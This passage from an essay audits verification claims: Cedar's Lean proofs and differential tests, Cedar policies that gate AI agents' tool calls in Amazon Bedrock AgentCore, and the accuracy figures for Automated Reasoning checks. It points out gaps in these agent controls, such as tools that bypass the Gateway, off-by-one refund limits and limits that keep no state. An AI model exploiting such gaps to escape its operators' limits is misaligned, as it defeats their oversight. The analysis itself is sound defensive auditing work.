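*How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) explains that the team wrote most of Cedar twice. The Lean version is a formal model of 1,673 lines, short enough for people to read. The production version has 15,693 lines of Rust, including faster algorithms, detailed error messages and parsers. The team proved in Lean that Cedar denies any request that matches a "forbid" policy and that the order of the policies doesn't affect the decision. They also proved that if Cedar's validator accepts a policy, running it never causes a type error, such as comparing two users as if they were numbers.

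The team considered compiling and shipping the Lean version, but thought it would be hard to maintain. They also considered proving the Rust code correct, but found the available tools too limited. Instead, they used differential testing, which runs both versions on the same random policies, data and requests and reports any disagreement. Csmith tested compilers in a similar way, but without using a proved compiler as the standard for the others.

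Each method found bugs:

| Method | Bugs found | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs about the Lean model | 4 | Validator |
| Comparing Lean and Rust | 10 | Authorization (6), validator (4) |
| Testing properties of the Rust code directly | 11 | Parser and printer (6), formatter (2), validator (3) |

A proof about the Lean model alone would not have revealed the ten disagreements, because the model could have had every property the team proved while the Rust code did something else. For example, the Rust code accepted network addresses containing numbers in base 8, which the model rejected. In another case, the model was wrong to reject "::", a valid abbreviation in a network address. Once, the two versions measured the length of a text in different units, and the team dropped that feature because they decided it would confuse users.

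Lean requires a proof that every function finishes. While writing that proof, the team also discovered that the validator ran forever on certain inputs. These inputs were so rare that random testing had never produced one.

It is one of nine missed bugs that Disselkoen and colleagues list. Another affected the Rust code for `in`, which checks, for instance, whether a user belongs to a group. Two concerned malformed policies, which neither method covered because the parser has no Lean model and the test programs produced only well-formed policies.

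The tests run for six hours a day on each property and usually produce millions of inputs, but that number can overstate how thoroughly they test the code. In a typical run of one test program, 35.5% of the policy conditions were just "true" or "false", which exercise very little of the code. A new program reduced the share to 9.7%. If three million independent random inputs produced no disagreement, an auditor could be 95% confident that the two versions disagree on fewer than one in a million inputs of the same kind. But Cedar's inputs aren't independent, and customers' policies may be of a different kind, so this is only a rough guide.

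### How Cedar limits AI agents

Cedar now controls what some AI agents can do. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced the service on March 3. A component called the Gateway sits between an agent and its tools, and Cedar decides whether to allow each request. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains that once a company attaches a policy to the Gateway, the Gateway blocks every request that no policy permits. A policy can use facts the AI model can't change, such as the customer tier in a login token, and values the model supplies, such as the size of a refund.

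Administrators can write the rules in English and have an AI model translate them into Cedar. Software then checks that the policies refer to real tools and looks for policies that allow everything, allow nothing or contain impossible conditions. In one of AWS's examples, a policy requires a customer to be in the "Gold" and "Platinum" tiers at the same time, so it can never allow a refund. These checks automate the tests for an empty theorem. Before a company changes its policies, the software can also prove whether the new ones allow more requests than the old ones.

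An ordinary mistranslation can pass these checks. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives the example of a rule that limits refunds to "$500 or less". The Cedar policy meant to enforce it contains the condition `context.input.amount < 500`, which excludes a refund of exactly $500. The policy is neither empty nor contradictory, so the analysis would not flag it. Testing refunds of $499, $500 and $501 would expose the error. This mistake blocks a valid refund, but a similar one could make a limit too generous.

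Cedar policies also keep no record of past requests. They can limit a single payment to 100, but they can limit the total only if the company includes the amount already spent in each request. The company then depends on that number being right, as it did with the spending guard's counter.

AWS promises to intercept and evaluate every agent action "through Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway", so the promise does not cover actions that bypass the Gateway. Whether all of an agent's tools are behind the Gateway depends on the customer's setup, which neither the proofs nor the differential tests cover. The customer's auditor should therefore list the tools and confirm the route each one takes.

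### Automated Reasoning checks

AWS also sells a service that checks what chatbots say. Automated Reasoning checks compares a chatbot's answer with a written policy, such as an airline's refund rules. An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, describe how it works:

1. AI models translate the policy document into logical rules. People can then correct the rules.
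2. When the chatbot answers a question, three AI models translate the exchange into premises and a conclusion.
3. If the translations agree, a solver checks whether the conclusion follows from the rules and the premises. If it does, the verdict is "Valid".

The solver also checks whether the premises contradict the rules. If they do, it returns "Impossible", because a contradiction would make any conclusion "Valid".

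The exact logic is useful when rules interact. In one example, a park charges $37.50 in the low season. Seniors get a 40% discount but pay a $10 processing fee, and there is a 10% tax. A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough, and the chatbot says no. The ordinary calculation supports the chatbot:

($37.50 × 0.6 + $10) × 1.1 = $35.75

But visitors can also buy credit at 60 cents on the dollar, although using it reduces the discount to 25%. The price before tax is then $38.125. The visitor covers $15 of it with credit that costs $9 and pays the remaining $23.125 in cash:

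($9 + $23.125) × 1.1 = $35.3375

The senior can get in with six cents to spare. The solver found this case and did not approve the chatbot's answer, but Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both judged it correct.

The translation is not exact. An airline policy stated that passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated get no refund, and listed exceptions much later. The AI-written rules applied the first statement without exceptions, so the service wrongly rejected a correct answer about a passenger who had been denied boarding. The rules can also leave out something that matters. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* warns that a policy might approve "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note" if it has no variable for whether a note is fake.

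### What the 99% measures

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses from LLMs" (large language models, the kind of AI model behind chatbots). AWS repeated the figure in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (June 2026).

The closest published result is a test by An and colleagues. They took 563 pairs of questions and answers about policy documents and ran each through the service three times, for 1,689 decisions:

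| | Service said "Valid" | Service gave another verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Answer was correct | 169 | 962 |
| Answer was not correct | 10 | 548 |

An and colleagues use "soundness" for the figure above 99%. They divide the 10 wrong approvals by all 1,689 decisions and subtract the result from 1, which gives 99.4%. This measure is looser than the soundness of a proof checker. It also differs from accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, which was 42.4%.

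The service is advertised as "detecting correct responses", and it detected 169 of 1,131, or 14.9%. A customer who sees a "Valid" verdict will probably want to know how often such verdicts are right. In this test, 169 of 179 were right, or 94.4%, so about one in 18 was wrong.

An and colleagues report all these numbers and acknowledge that a service can raise its score on their measure by withholding approval. A service that never approved anything would score 100%. They chose the measure because their customers run chatbots with thousands of conversations a day and want to know how often any given request leads to a wrong approval. Low detection is also less harmful than it sounds because a company can send an unapproved answer to a person or have the chatbot revise it. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of approved answers from 9% to 46%, although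 the service itself judged the answers.

The main test used uncorrected rules. In a smaller test on an airline's refund policy, people spent several hours correcting the rules, and the service then approved 20 of 44 correct answers and none of the 18 others. That is encouraging, but 20 approvals without a mistake are consistent with a true error rate of up to about 14%, and the people who corrected the rules had already seen about two-thirds of the test cases.

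No independent test of the 99% figure appears to exist. The test data are not public, and *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026), a paper by outside researchers, repeats the figure from the developers' own benchmarks. Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025) first posted their paper about the service in November, three months after the advertisement, so the advertised figure may come from an earlier test.

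### Four verdicts

An auditor can end with one of four verdicts:

- **Empty.** The theorem would hold whatever the system did.
- **About a formal model with no shown link.** The theorem has content, but nobody has shown that the deployed system behaves like the model.
- **About a named component.** Proofs or systematic tests connect the theorem to a particular piece of software, but not to the whole product.
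- **About the deployed system under listed and checked assumptions.** Someone has written down every known assumption and checked it for the version in use.

The verdict applies to a claim, so a single paper can receive more than one:

| Claim | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment contracts: three supporting results | Empty | They hold for any property or function, or assume their conclusion |
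| Alignment contracts: central theorem | Formal model, no shown link | There is no monitor to compare with the model |
| LeanGuard | Named component | The proved policy check is the one that runs |
| Cedar | Named component | Daily tests compare the production code with the proved model |
| Automated Reasoning checks | Formal model, no shown link | The solver's result is about a translation that is sometimes wrong |

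The last verdict is debatable, because AWS did measure the link between answers and their translations. But about one approval in 18 was wrong in that measurement, and the result is weak evidence about a new customer's policy. The customer has a proof about formulas and a statistic about how often such formulas match the text. Cedar's tests aren't a proof either, but its developers fixed every disagreement they found and kept testing.

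None of these claims qualifies for the fourth verdict. A company using Cedar could reach it for a narrow claim, such as "this agent can't issue a refund above $500". It would have to confirm that every refund passes through the Gateway, test the policy at its limits, and check that the amount in the request is the amount the bank pays. It would have to repeat those checks after each change.

An accurate claim uses "proved" only for the formal object and "tested" or "assumed" for whatever connects that object to the product. It also gives the numbers a customer would need. For Cedar, a fair sentence would be, "We proved in Lean that our model of Cedar denies every request that a 'forbid' policy matches, and we test the production code against that model every day."

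AWS's advertisement for Automated Reasoning checks needs more repair. Based on the published test, it could read:

> In our own test, Automated Reasoning checks wrongly approved an answer in 10 of 1,689 decisions (0.6%). It approved 15% of the correct answers, and 94% of its approvals were right. AI models translated the policies and answers into logic, and nobody corrected the translated policies. A solver then checked the logic exactly. An approval covers only the parts of an answer that the translated policy can express. Results for your policy may differ, so it's worth testing before you rely on approvals.
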